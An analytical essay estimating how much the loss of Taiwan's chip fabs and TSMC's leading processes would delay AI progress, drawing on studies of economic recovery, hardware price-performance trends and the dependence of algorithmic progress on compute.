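Output losses from financial crises were also very persistent in the large set of rich and poor countries that Cerra and Saxena (2008) studied in *Growth Dynamics*. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, estimated the lasting loss of output at 5% for balance-of-payments crises, 10% for banking crises and 15% when both happened together. Growth typically returned to its old rate but did not rise enough above it for output to catch up. However, the 2008 paper found a partial rebound after civil wars.

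These estimates are open to dispute, because Teulings and Zubanov showed in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?* that the standard method for tracing output after a crisis is very sensitive to errors in the statistical model. But recent history lends the broad result some support, since advanced economies were still far below their pre-2008 trends a decade after the financial crisis.

Recoveries can also be quick. In *Global Shocks, Institutional Development, and Trade Restrictions*, Aizenman, Ito and colleagues (2025) examined 419 recessions in 101 economies between 1990 and 2022 and found that deeper recessions tended to lead to stronger recoveries. Milton Friedman had compared this pattern to a plucked guitar string, which springs back harder the further it is pulled. In ten industrialised economies, COVID-19 reduced output much more than the 2008 crisis did, but output recovered faster.

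This is encouraging for a blockade, which would stop production and leave the fabs standing, much as the lockdowns did with most workplaces. But the study measures recovery from the lowest point over four and eight quarters, and an economy can rebound strongly on that measure while still being below its old trend. The pattern was also weaker in countries with poor institutions and high trade barriers, and a war over Taiwan would probably raise trade barriers.

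### A change of level or a change of slope?

The cyclone and crisis studies mostly concern whether output recovers after its level drops. A shock can also change the growth rate, and it can be hard to distinguish this from a drop in level in the data.

Standard tests can mistake a steady trend with one break in level or slope for a path that every small shock shifts permanently. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) dealt with this by allowing one break in the trend of each economic series. The break was a sudden change in level for the 1929 crash and a change in slope for US output after the 1973 oil shock. With these breaks included, ordinary fluctuations in most of the series faded away and only the two big shocks had lasting effects.

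So the same analysis includes three of the four representations: catch-up after ordinary ups and downs, a level drop in 1929, and slower growth after 1973. A loss of chip factories would be a supply shock, as 1973 was, but that isn't enough reason to expect the same pattern, since the change in slope after 1973 doesn't prove that expensive oil caused it. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, also challenged Perron's treatment of the two events, because a researcher who picks the break dates after looking at the data can make the breaks seem more certain than they are.

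### Can people rebuild what they lost?

The strongest evidence for catch-up comes from Japan. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied 303 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. Allied bombing hit 66 cities, destroying almost half of their buildings and two-thirds of their productive capacity. About 80% of the cities in the sample were virtually untouched, so Davis and Weinstein could compare them with the bombed ones.

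Davis and Weinstein estimated how much of the bombing's effect on each city's share of the population later reversed. On their scale, 0 means the loss was permanent and −1 means the city made it up completely. The simplest estimate for 1960 was −1.05. After they allowed for cities that were growing quickly before the war, the estimate was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965. These adjusted estimates imply that the typical city had made up about three-quarters of its loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

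If a gap shrinks by 76% in the 13 years from 1947 to 1960, it halves about every six years. At that rate, the delays in the running example are about 11 months at the near milestone and seven months at the far one. These figures are only rough, because the cities closed the rest of the gap faster after 1960.

Government money explains little of the recovery. The populations of the four worst-hit cities grew by 55 to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, a follow-up study, found that bombed cities typically regained even the specific industries they had before.

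There are two problems with applying this to chips. First, the results concern each city's share of Japan's total, not the total itself. Taiwan might regain its share of chipmaking after a war, but world output could still be far below its old path. Second, most of the cities' residents survived. In cities with casualties, deaths averaged 1% of the population, so many people could move back. Hiroshima is a partial exception, because it lost more than 20% of its population and still returned to its pre-war growth trend.

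*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) separated the loss of people from the loss of buildings more directly. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of the scientists lowered research output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output varies), and the drop persisted. Losing 10% of the buildings and equipment temporarily lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations.

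Equipment can be hard to replace too. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) summarises research by Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler on fires, floods and explosions in laboratories. Scientists who lost only generic equipment recovered quickly, but those who lost specialised equipment and materials built up over years produced less research for a long time. Scientists in older laboratories, whose equipment was probably more out of date, were more likely to change direction and recover.

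A leading-edge fab contains both kinds of equipment. Its owner can order another lithography machine from ASML, but the settings that make thousands of process steps work together are closer to a scientist's specialised apparatus. If TSMC's engineers survived and could work with new machines, they could recreate much of that setup, so it would be reasonable to project a slow catch-up. If the engineers were lost, some of the gap in compute might remain long after the new buildings were finished.

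Waldinger's result doesn't mean the world would lose the knowledge forever. A scientist dismissed in Germany could continue working abroad, and so could an engineer who leaves Taiwan. Samsung and Intel could also learn much of what TSMC knows, given enough time and production. A forecast of world compute therefore depends more on whether the engineers can keep working somewhere than on whether they can return to their old fabs.

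## How far would losing the best chip-making process set hardware back?

Losing TSMC's two newest process generations would cut the number of operations a dollar of AI hardware buys by about a third to a half. At the recent pace of improvement, that is one to two years of progress. The setback is shorter than the six years or so TSMC takes to bring out two generations, at about three years each, because better design has also done much to make AI chips cheaper to use. The loss could grow over time if the engineers who develop new processes were gone too.

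### Fewer chips and worse chips

A newer process fits more transistors (the switches that do the calculating) into the same area of silicon, and each operation uses less power. If the best process were lost, designers would have to use an older one or a rival's, and each wafer would yield less compute. A forecaster therefore can't work out how much compute the world has lost from the number of lost wafers alone.

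Suppose Taiwan makes 60% of the wafers for AI chips, and each wafer made elsewhere provides 36% less compute, a plausible penalty for being two generations behind. The other wafers then supply only 30% of the world's new compute, so losing Taiwan removes 70% of it rather than 60%. If the surviving output grows as before, the delay rises from 10½ to 14 months at the near milestone and from 1.15 to 1.5 years at the far one.

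Shares measured in wafers or factory capacity need this correction, but the 60% in the running example doesn't, because it is already a share of compute.

### What has made AI chips better value?

Price-performance has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016, which works out to the same 49% a year over nine years.

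Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.76 times as much computing power in a Blackwell GB200 as in an H100, and 2.33 times as much in a Blackwell GB300. TSMC makes the H100 and Blackwell on versions of the same process generation, so a better process explains very little of the jump.

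Nvidia's own account of the longer run points the same way. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) divides a thousandfold gain in the speed of a single chip over ten years into its causes. A later version of the slides, published by the National Academies, extends this to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years:

| Cause | Gain in speed | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 times | 41% |
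| Complex instructions, which start many multiplications with one command | 12.5 times | 30% |
| Better process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 times | 13% |
| Sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero | 2 times | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | 2 times | 8% |

A threefold gain in 12 years is about 10% a year. Epoch AI's measure rises more slowly than Nvidia's because it multiplies operations by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter formats raises it little. Even so, the process would account for only about 23% of Epoch AI's trend.

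Epoch AI's older *Predicting GPU Performance* seems to contradict this. It examined 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of their progress, but it measured speed on 32-bit numbers, so it could not capture gains from shorter formats. More cores also need more transistors, and so do the circuits behind Nvidia's complex instructions. Nvidia's split therefore probably gives the process too little credit.

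Dean attributes a much larger share of the gain to the process. For the step from Blackwell to Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, Dean forecast in 2025 a factor of 1.7 from moving from N4 to N3, 1.2 from a larger chip and 1.1 from everything else, so the process accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

These estimates differ partly because some gains from design are hard to repeat. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. The gains from sparsity are also limited, so the chip-making process may well matter more in the next ten years than it did in the last ten.

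Most of this accounting counts peak operations and leaves out memory and packaging, but in real work chips often have to wait for data from memory. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while raw compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

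Many of these gains could continue on an older process. Memory makers have their own production lines, and some chips, such as Groq's, avoid separate memory by storing data on the processor. According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, on-chip memory barely shrank in the move to N3, so a design like Groq's would lose relatively little by going back to N4. Advanced packaging lets a designer join two pieces of silicon into one large chip, but the buyer pays for both pieces.

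Price-performance also depends on how much profit the price includes. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much computing power in Google's TPU v6e as in Nvidia's GB300, a bigger difference than most estimates of the gain from two process generations. Much of this gap arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large margin.

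### How far behind are the alternatives?

TSMC has introduced a new process generation about every three years. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, N3 was in its fourth year of volume production that year. N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2026). The next full generation, A14, should follow in late 2028.

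Intel and Samsung trail by roughly one generation. The research firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that Intel's 18A and Samsung's 2-nanometre process fit about a quarter fewer transistors into a given area than N2. Stratechery describes Intel as not fully caught up but "in the ballpark". Samsung's yields are also a worry, although big customers are interested. TrendForce relays a report that Google's chip team visited Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, to discuss how much it could supply. Chinese chips are further behind, and Dean estimates that they trail Nvidia's by about three years.

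TSMC's own foreign fabs are further behind its Taiwanese fabs than Intel is. Arizona will start making N3 chips in 2027, nearly five years after Taiwan did. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Japan's government approved N3 production at TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, with a start date of December 2028. That is six years after N3 production began in Taiwan and about when A14 production should begin there. The Kumamoto fab's first phase will make just 6,000 N3 wafers a month.

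Losing the newest process would matter less in the next year or two than later, because most AI chips don't use it yet. In the last quarter of 2025, 79% of the spending in Epoch AI's data went to Blackwell chips, which use the process generation already running in Arizona. Falling back to Arizona's process would therefore barely reduce the quality of today's AI chips. It would set Rubin back one process generation, and later chips further.

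### Does Taiwan forbid exporting its newest process?

Taiwan's government wants the newest process to stay on the island, but its rule about this is less settled than many reports suggest.

Taiwan's government has repeatedly changed its position on how far foreign fabs must stay behind those in Taiwan. A minister dismissed as "old-time rules" the limits on overseas production that had kept foreign fabs two generations behind (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwanese govt clears TSMC to make 2nm chips abroad*). The premier later confirmed a policy called N-1, which requires foreign fabs to stay one generation behind (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*). Officials then considered returning to a two-generation gap, or N-2 (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*).

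The legal basis would be Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Statute, which requires companies to get approval before making certain investments abroad. According to a legal summary that Nenni shares in *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead*, the article is not yet in force because Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs hasn't issued the detailed regulations. Under the text the ministry published, the cabinet sets the start date.

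The ministry does review individual projects. In March 2026 it approved the change to N3 at Kumamoto (Tseng and Shih, 2026, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*). In July, after TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, the cabinet said it would work to keep the most advanced technology at home. *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) mentions no rule on how many generations behind overseas fabs must be. N-2 is best treated as a policy aim that Taiwan can pursue project by project.

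Even a strict version would be open to dispute. Arizona's N3 chips will be one generation behind N2 in 2027, but two behind A16 if that process, a version of N2 that delivers power through the back of the chip, counts as a new generation.

For a forecast, TSMC's construction schedule matters more than Taiwan's exact rule, because the schedule already keeps the foreign fabs about two generations behind. Taiwan might waive its restrictions immediately after a war, but Arizona would still need machines for the newer process and engineers who know it.

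### What would two lost generations cost?

Suppose designers lose N2 and N3 and have to go back to the N5 family, which includes N4. In practice, N3 fitted about 35% more transistors than N5 into the densest chips, and TSMC advertises at least 15% more for N2 than for N3. The combined gain is 1.35 × 1.15 = 1.55 times as many transistors. If a wafer costs the same and speed is proportional to the number of transistors, going back two generations cuts operations per dollar to 1/1.55, or 64%, of their previous level. If operations per dollar grow 49% a year, making up the difference takes log(1.55) / log(1.49) = 1.1 years. Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth trend gives a range of 0.9 to 1.4 years.

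Limited power makes the loss worse, because older processes use more power for the same work. According to TSMC, N3 needs about 32% less power than N5, and N2 needs 25–30% less than N3, so a chip on N2 uses about half as much power as one on N5. A data centre that had to use N5 instead of N2 and couldn't get a bigger grid connection could therefore do only about half as many operations, which is a loss of 1.8 years of progress.

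Wafers made on older processes are cheaper, however, which makes the loss smaller. If each new generation lowers the cost of a transistor by at most 18%, going back two generations raises it by at most 49%, which equals one year of the trend. Older wafers might not stay this cheap during a shortage.

| Assumption about two lost generations | Fall in operations for the same budget | Years at the current trend |
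|---|---|---|
| Each generation cuts the cost of a transistor by 18% | 33% | 1.0 |
| Wafers cost the same, and speed depends on density | 36% | 1.1 |
| Electricity is the limit | 51% | 1.8 |
| Each generation is worth 1.7 times, as Dean estimates for N3 | 65% | 2.7 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because the density gain from N2 is less than half the gain from N3. A range of one to two years seems reasonable. That range leaves out the time designers need to adapt a chip to another company's process, during which they would have no new chips from that process to sell.

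### A later curve or a flatter one?

If Intel and Samsung keep improving at the usual pace, the price-performance curve shifts one or two years later and stays parallel to the old one. If the loss of TSMC's research team slows everyone down, the curve is also flatter, and the gap from the old curve keeps widening.

A big part of the risk is losing TSMC's researchers, since most of them work in Taiwan, as Taiwanese science official Lin Fa-cheng has pointed out. TSMC also collects data on defects and machine settings from every site, according to Tom's Hardware, so that engineers can fix a problem in one fab and copy the fix to the rest. If the fabs in Taiwan were lost, the Arizona fabs would lose most of that data.

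*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) followed seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that costs fell by about 20% on average each time a company's accumulated production doubled. At that rate, a company that had made a tenth as many chips as TSMC on a comparable process would have costs about 2.1 times TSMC's.

Companies in the study also learned from their rivals. A chip made by another company added about a third as much experience as one of their own, whether or not that company was in the same country. At that rate, a chipmaker with 10% of world output gets three-quarters of its learning from other companies' production. If Taiwan's 60% disappeared, that chipmaker would learn half as fast, even though its own fabs were untouched.

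The same study also found that experience with one generation of chips helped with the next in only two of the seven generations. Most generations therefore gave latecomers something close to a fresh start, which makes a permanent lead less likely. But memory chips of the 1980s were much simpler than today's AI processors, so the 20% figure and the fresh start may not carry over exactly.

Developing a new generation also takes research, and the amount needed keeps rising. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The productivity of this research has fallen by about 7% a year, so chipmakers have to expand their research by about 7% a year just to maintain the same pace. A sudden loss of TSMC's staff would leave them well short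 of the research they need.

How much this slows AI hardware depends on the share of progress that comes from the process. Using the 23% implied by Nvidia's figures and the two-thirds implied by Dean's gives very different results:

| Process improvement after the shock | Yearly growth in price-performance, Nvidia's share | Wait for a tenfold gain | Yearly growth, Dean's share | Wait for a tenfold gain |
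|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.49 times | 5.8 years | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |
| Half as fast | 1.42 times | 6.5 years | 1.31 times | 8.6 years |
| None | 1.36 times | 7.5 years | 1.15 times | 16.8 years |

The bottom row is unlikely to hold for long, because Intel and Samsung have their own research teams and much of the progress comes from ASML and other toolmakers outside Taiwan. They would also be following an approach that TSMC has already shown to work, which is usually easier than developing a new one. Half speed is a more plausible guess if TSMC's team is lost. If that lasted for eight years, the upper end of the estimated time to replace the fabs and engineers, it would add 0.9 to 2.6 years to the initial setback.

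Rivals might eventually catch up because TSMC was about to slow down anyway. *Predicting GPU Performance* projected that progress in graphics chips would stop between 2027 and 2035 as transistors approached their physical limits. If TSMC would have reached such a limit, a rival developing the same technology would reach it too, only later. A forecaster whose baseline already includes this limit shouldn't also assume that losing TSMC permanently slows progress.

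### Which forecasts does this change most?

Hardware quality matters most in forecasts where spending eventually stops growing quickly. In Cotra's 2020 report, for example, spending on the largest training run rises quickly until it reaches a fixed share of the economy. After that, nearly all growth in effective compute has to come from cheaper hardware and better software. The report's central assumption is that price-performance doubles about every two and a half years. At that pace, a two-generation loss, a factor of 1.55, takes 1.6 years to make up, compared with 1.1 years at today's faster trend.

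Since then, spending has been the larger force. If the biggest cloud companies' spending keeps growing 1.7 times a year, new money alone makes up for a one-off loss of two generations in about ten months. Together with the usual improvement in chips, it takes about six. The difference is larger when the curve becomes flatter:

| What happens to chips | Wait for 100 times the compute, spending up 1.7 times a year | The same wait with flat spending |
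|---|---|---|
| They improve as before | 5.0 years | 11.5 years |
| Process improvement stops, Nvidia's share | 5.5 years | 15.0 years |
| Process improvement stops, Dean's share | 6.9 years | 33.6 years |

A complete stop in process improvement sets hardware back by half a year to two years if spending is growing fast, and by three and a half to 22 years if spending is flat. A forecaster who expects AI to arrive during the current investment boom can therefore assume that losing the process adds only modestly to the setback from losing the fabs. One who expects the boom to end first needs to estimate how much of TSMC's research would survive.

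## Does software progress soften the loss or shrink with it?

Software progress softens a loss of compute at first, but much of the benefit fades, because software research needs compute too. If software efficiency triples every year whatever happens to chips, a 60% drop in compute delays AI by about 6 months instead of 14. If software progress depends entirely on compute for experiments, the delay to distant milestones goes back up to 14 months. The evidence suggests a delay of about 10 to 13 months.

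### How large is the cushion?

In the running example, physical compute grows 2.2 times a year. If software also gets three times as efficient every year, effective compute grows 6.6 times a year and makes up a 60% loss much sooner:

delay = log(2.5) / log(2.2 × 3) = 0.49 years, or about 6 months

Nobody knows the rate of software progress precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that are mostly between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, based on a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. A 60% drop would cause a delay of about seven months at 2-fold a year, three and a half at 10-fold and just over two at 50-fold.

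The estimates may not measure the same thing, even where they agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that some concern the compute needed to train a model and others the cost of running one. A forecast with milestones in training compute needs the estimates that concern training.

### What if software research needs chips too?

Researchers test new algorithms by training models with them, so fewer chips mean fewer experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* represents this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. In slightly different notation, it is:

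yearly growth of software = constant × (compute for experiments)^e / (level of software)^b

The exponent e measures how strongly research responds to compute, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Software can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, so the level of software ends up proportional to compute raised to the power e/b. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year and software 3-fold, e/b must be log(3) / log(2.2) = 1.39.

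Now suppose that compute falls by 60% and then grows at its old rate. Software improves more slowly for a while, until it is at 0.4^1.39 = 28% of the level it would have had without the loss. Effective compute is then 40% × 28% = 11% of what it would have been. It grows by a factor of 6.6 a year, so making up the difference takes 1.16 years, the same 14 months as with no software progress.

In this model, the link to software increases the loss and the growth rate by the same factor, so the two effects always cancel. This is because effective compute is proportional to physical compute raised to the power 1 + e/b.

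But the second effect takes time, because researchers keep what they have already discovered. About half of the adjustment happens within one doubling time of compute (10½ months) if e is 1, but takes almost three years if e is 0.3.

The table shows the delay for three kinds of shock. The near and far milestones are now the amounts of effective compute the world would have reached on the original dates, 1.4 and 5.8 years after the shock. The columns where software needs compute assume e = 1.

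| Shock to physical compute | Near milestone, software unaffected | Near milestone, software needs compute | Far milestone, software unaffected | Far milestone, software needs compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% level drop | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 14 months |
| Three-year halt in chip production | 12 months | 2.4 years | 15 months | 3.0 years |
| Log growth rate halved for good | 4 months | 9 months | 1.5 years | 4.8 years |

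The assumption about software changes the date of the far milestone by 8 months after a level drop, but by more than 3 years after a permanent slowdown. The 4.8 years would be 5.8 if software slowed down immediately. With e at 0.3, the level drop delays the near milestone by 9 months and the far one by 12. If software is unaffected, a shock that removes only fabs delays the near milestone by less than 4 months and the far one by just under 6.

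Between the two extremes there is a simple rule for the level drop. Let f be the share of software progress that comes from growth in compute and would end if compute stopped growing. The long-run delay is then:

delay = (1 − f) × 6 months + f × 14 months

### What would a tenfold cut do?

All of this assumes that compute starts growing again straight after the shock. A 2026 analysis built on the AI Futures Project's model covers a harsher case, in which an AI company loses 90% of its research compute and never gets any more. The median estimate is that progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

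The analysis had to change how the model calculates effective compute. Davidson's takeoff model, GATE and the AI Futures Project's usual model all multiply today's software efficiency by all the training compute ever spent. That works well enough while compute grows smoothly, but there are two ways to put a sudden cut into such a model, and both go wrong:

- **Cut the accumulated total tenfold.** The company's capability falls tenfold overnight, as if it had lost its best model and had to train it again on a smaller budget. In fact the company still has that model, can keep training it and can use it for research. This overstates the harm.
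- **Keep the accumulated total.** Software goes on improving, and the model applies every new algorithm to all the training the company has ever done, including runs that finished years earlier. In fact a company benefits from a new training algorithm only by spending compute on it, and it now has a tenth as much to spend. This understates the harm.

The revised version multiplies software by the flow of training compute instead. Each year the company adds effective compute equal to that year's training operations times its software efficiency at the time. A better algorithm therefore raises the effective compute from future training but not from past training.

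The slowdown factor can be derived from three quantities: yearly training operations T, software efficiency S and the effective compute accumulated so far E. Effective compute grows at the rate T × S / E. If T stays constant, this rate moves towards the growth rate of software, because S / E, and with it the growth rate of E, rises when E grows more slowly than S and falls when E grows faster.

Suppose two companies are at the same level of E and each has a fixed amount of compute, but one has 1/k as much compute as the other and progresses 1/N as fast.

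1. Its growth rate T × S / E is N times lower, but its T is k times lower. Its S must therefore be k/N times higher. The company with less compute needs better software to reach the same capability.
2. Having k times less compute for experiments slows its software research by a factor of k^e.
3. Its better software slows research further, by a factor of (k/N)^b, because the easy ideas are gone.
4. These two factors together must equal the whole slowdown, so N = k^e × (k/N)^b. Solving for N gives:

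N = k^((b + e) / (1 + b))

The extreme cases make sense. If ideas get harder to find extremely fast, b is very large and N approaches k, so a tenfold cut slows progress tenfold. If they don't get harder at all, b is zero and N is k^e, the direct effect of running fewer experiments.

Right after the cut, progress slows tenfold because the company is doing a tenth of its usual training. The slowdown then eases towards sixfold as software improvements accumulate. The result depends only slightly on when the cut comes. At the median settings, N stays between about 5.2 and 6 across capability levels, and it is around 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can automate coding.

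A real cut might be worse than this because the calculation treats all AI development as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute.

With the same exponent, a smaller loss of 60% would make progress about 2.0 times slower (range 1.6 to 2.3) than at a company that keeps all its compute but adds no more. If compute regrows 2.2-fold a year after a 90% loss, the delay is about 2.9 years however far away the milestone is. If compute stays at the reduced level, the delay is longer for more distant milestones. The bookkeeping also matters much less when growth continues, because at 6.6-fold a year the first year's training is worth over five times all earlier training.

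Freezing compute at its existing level, without cutting it, is the closest equivalent to a complete and permanent halt in chip production. In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, freezing compute at the start of 2027 delays the arrival of AI that can automate coding from 2030 to 2039. Freezing compute at the start of 2029 delays the arrival of that AI by only about a year, because companies have already installed most of the chips they need by then.

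### How much of software progress really depends on compute?

The best evidence for a strong link comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They trained small language models with various improvements removed and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Together, the tested improvements made training less than ten times more efficient at small scale, while an earlier estimate put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

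Most of the missing gains seem to appear only at large scale. The biggest change was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and his co-authors extrapolate this to about 350 times at the scale of 2023's models. They attribute 88% of the gains they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Both changes increase efficiency more as compute grows.

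If that is right, much of what forecasters call software progress is a by-product of larger training runs. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency rises 63% a year when new models are compared with LSTMs, but not at all when they are compared with ordinary Transformers. They conclude that limits on compute, including limits on chip supply, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

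With f at 0.88, a 60% drop sets progress back by 13 months. There would be hardly any grace period, because the gains depend on the size of the training run itself, not on years of earlier experiments.

The study's weak point is its extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Epoch AI notes that the study extends its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It also covers only the first stage of training and stops at 2023. Epoch AI adds that AI improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

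Barnett (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each from the paper that introduced it. Half would have been possible with just eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing them could still take many chips at once.

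The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one covers what it takes to discover an idea and the other what it takes to benefit from it. The researchers who invented the Transformer used a single machine with eight chips, but most of its advantage appeared later, when companies trained much larger models. If chips were scarce, researchers could keep finding ideas like this and still have to wait for the benefit.

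Barnett's count also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at full scale and everything companies keep secret. It treats all innovations as equally valuable, so the half that a compute cap would allow could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The hardware behind a typical innovation has been growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year and, if that continues, will reach roughly 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is still tiny next to the millions of chips in use, so a shortage would mostly reduce how many experiments companies can run at once, rather than make any particular one impossible.

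Companies behave as if experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

A chip shortage may slow improvements in data less than other software progress, because companies can test many ways of filtering data on small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that combined a typical model design and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed, small amount of compute, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. But the gains from data might be smaller for large models, which can train on a lot of low-quality text without much harm.

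The combined gain in that experiment was 1.57 times a year, about 41% of a threefold improvement in logarithmic terms. If the rest comes from scale, f is 0.59. This probably overstates f somewhat, because the experiment left out synthetic data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and everything companies do after the first stage of training.

The economic models give similar values. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes a variant of its equation with human researchers, in which researchers get two-thirds of the weight and compute gets one-third. At the growth rates in the running example, with staff growing 1.6 times a year, f is about 0.45. In the AI Futures Project's model, compute for experiments accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

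| Basis for the estimate | Share of software progress tied to compute (f) | Long-run delay from a 60% drop |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with researchers included | 0.45 | 9½ months |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, if software otherwise triples each year | 0.59 | 10½ months |
| AI Futures Project's model | 0.7 | 11½ months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.88 | 13 months |

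### Could more researchers make up for fewer chips?

If researchers can replace chips, a company that loses compute could hire more people, design its experiments more carefully and fall behind less. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this substitution in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Using data from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff as chips became cheaper relative to salaries.

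The two estimates of how easily researchers can replace chips contradict each other. If research depends on the total amount of compute, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which means researchers can replace chips quite easily. If it depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models, the elasticity is about zero, and extra researchers don't help without more experiments.

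Even if the second answer is right, a chip shock might not slow research much. In that version, the number of large experiments is research compute divided by the compute used to train the largest models. If both fell by 60%, companies could run as many experiments as before on smaller models. Research would slow down only if companies kept working at the old scale. However, evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that discoveries at a smaller scale could be worth less.

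Neither estimate is very reliable, since they rest on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that it used nine times as much for research as for training, although the two sources may define research differently.

### What did Chinese developers manage with fewer chips?

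Chinese AI companies are a partial test, because US export controls have limited their access to the best chips. Within months and with less training compute, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, though Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough chips.

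This is decent evidence that a company can do good software research with relatively few chips, but weaker evidence of what would happen if the whole world had fewer. Epoch AI suggests that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain part of DeepSeek's success. Distillation can cut the cost of training enormously, but somebody has to train the stronger model first. After a war over Taiwan, the leading companies would be short of chips too, and they would have no stronger models to distill.

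Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that Chinese companies use about as large a share of their research compute for experiments as OpenAI does, so DeepSeek's rapid progress also doesn't show that experiments are unnecessary.

### What changes when AI does the research?

So far, humans have done most of the research. Once AI systems do it, better software will also provide more and better researchers, and progress could speed up even without new chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* rules this out by assuming that only compute limits research, so its equation applies only until such a feedback loop takes off.

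In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought simulates software progress once AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation holds compute constant, much as a complete halt in chip production would. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress then happen in less than one year.

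On this view, losing fabs before AI takes over research would delay the start of a burst of rapid progress, while losing them afterwards would do little to stop it.

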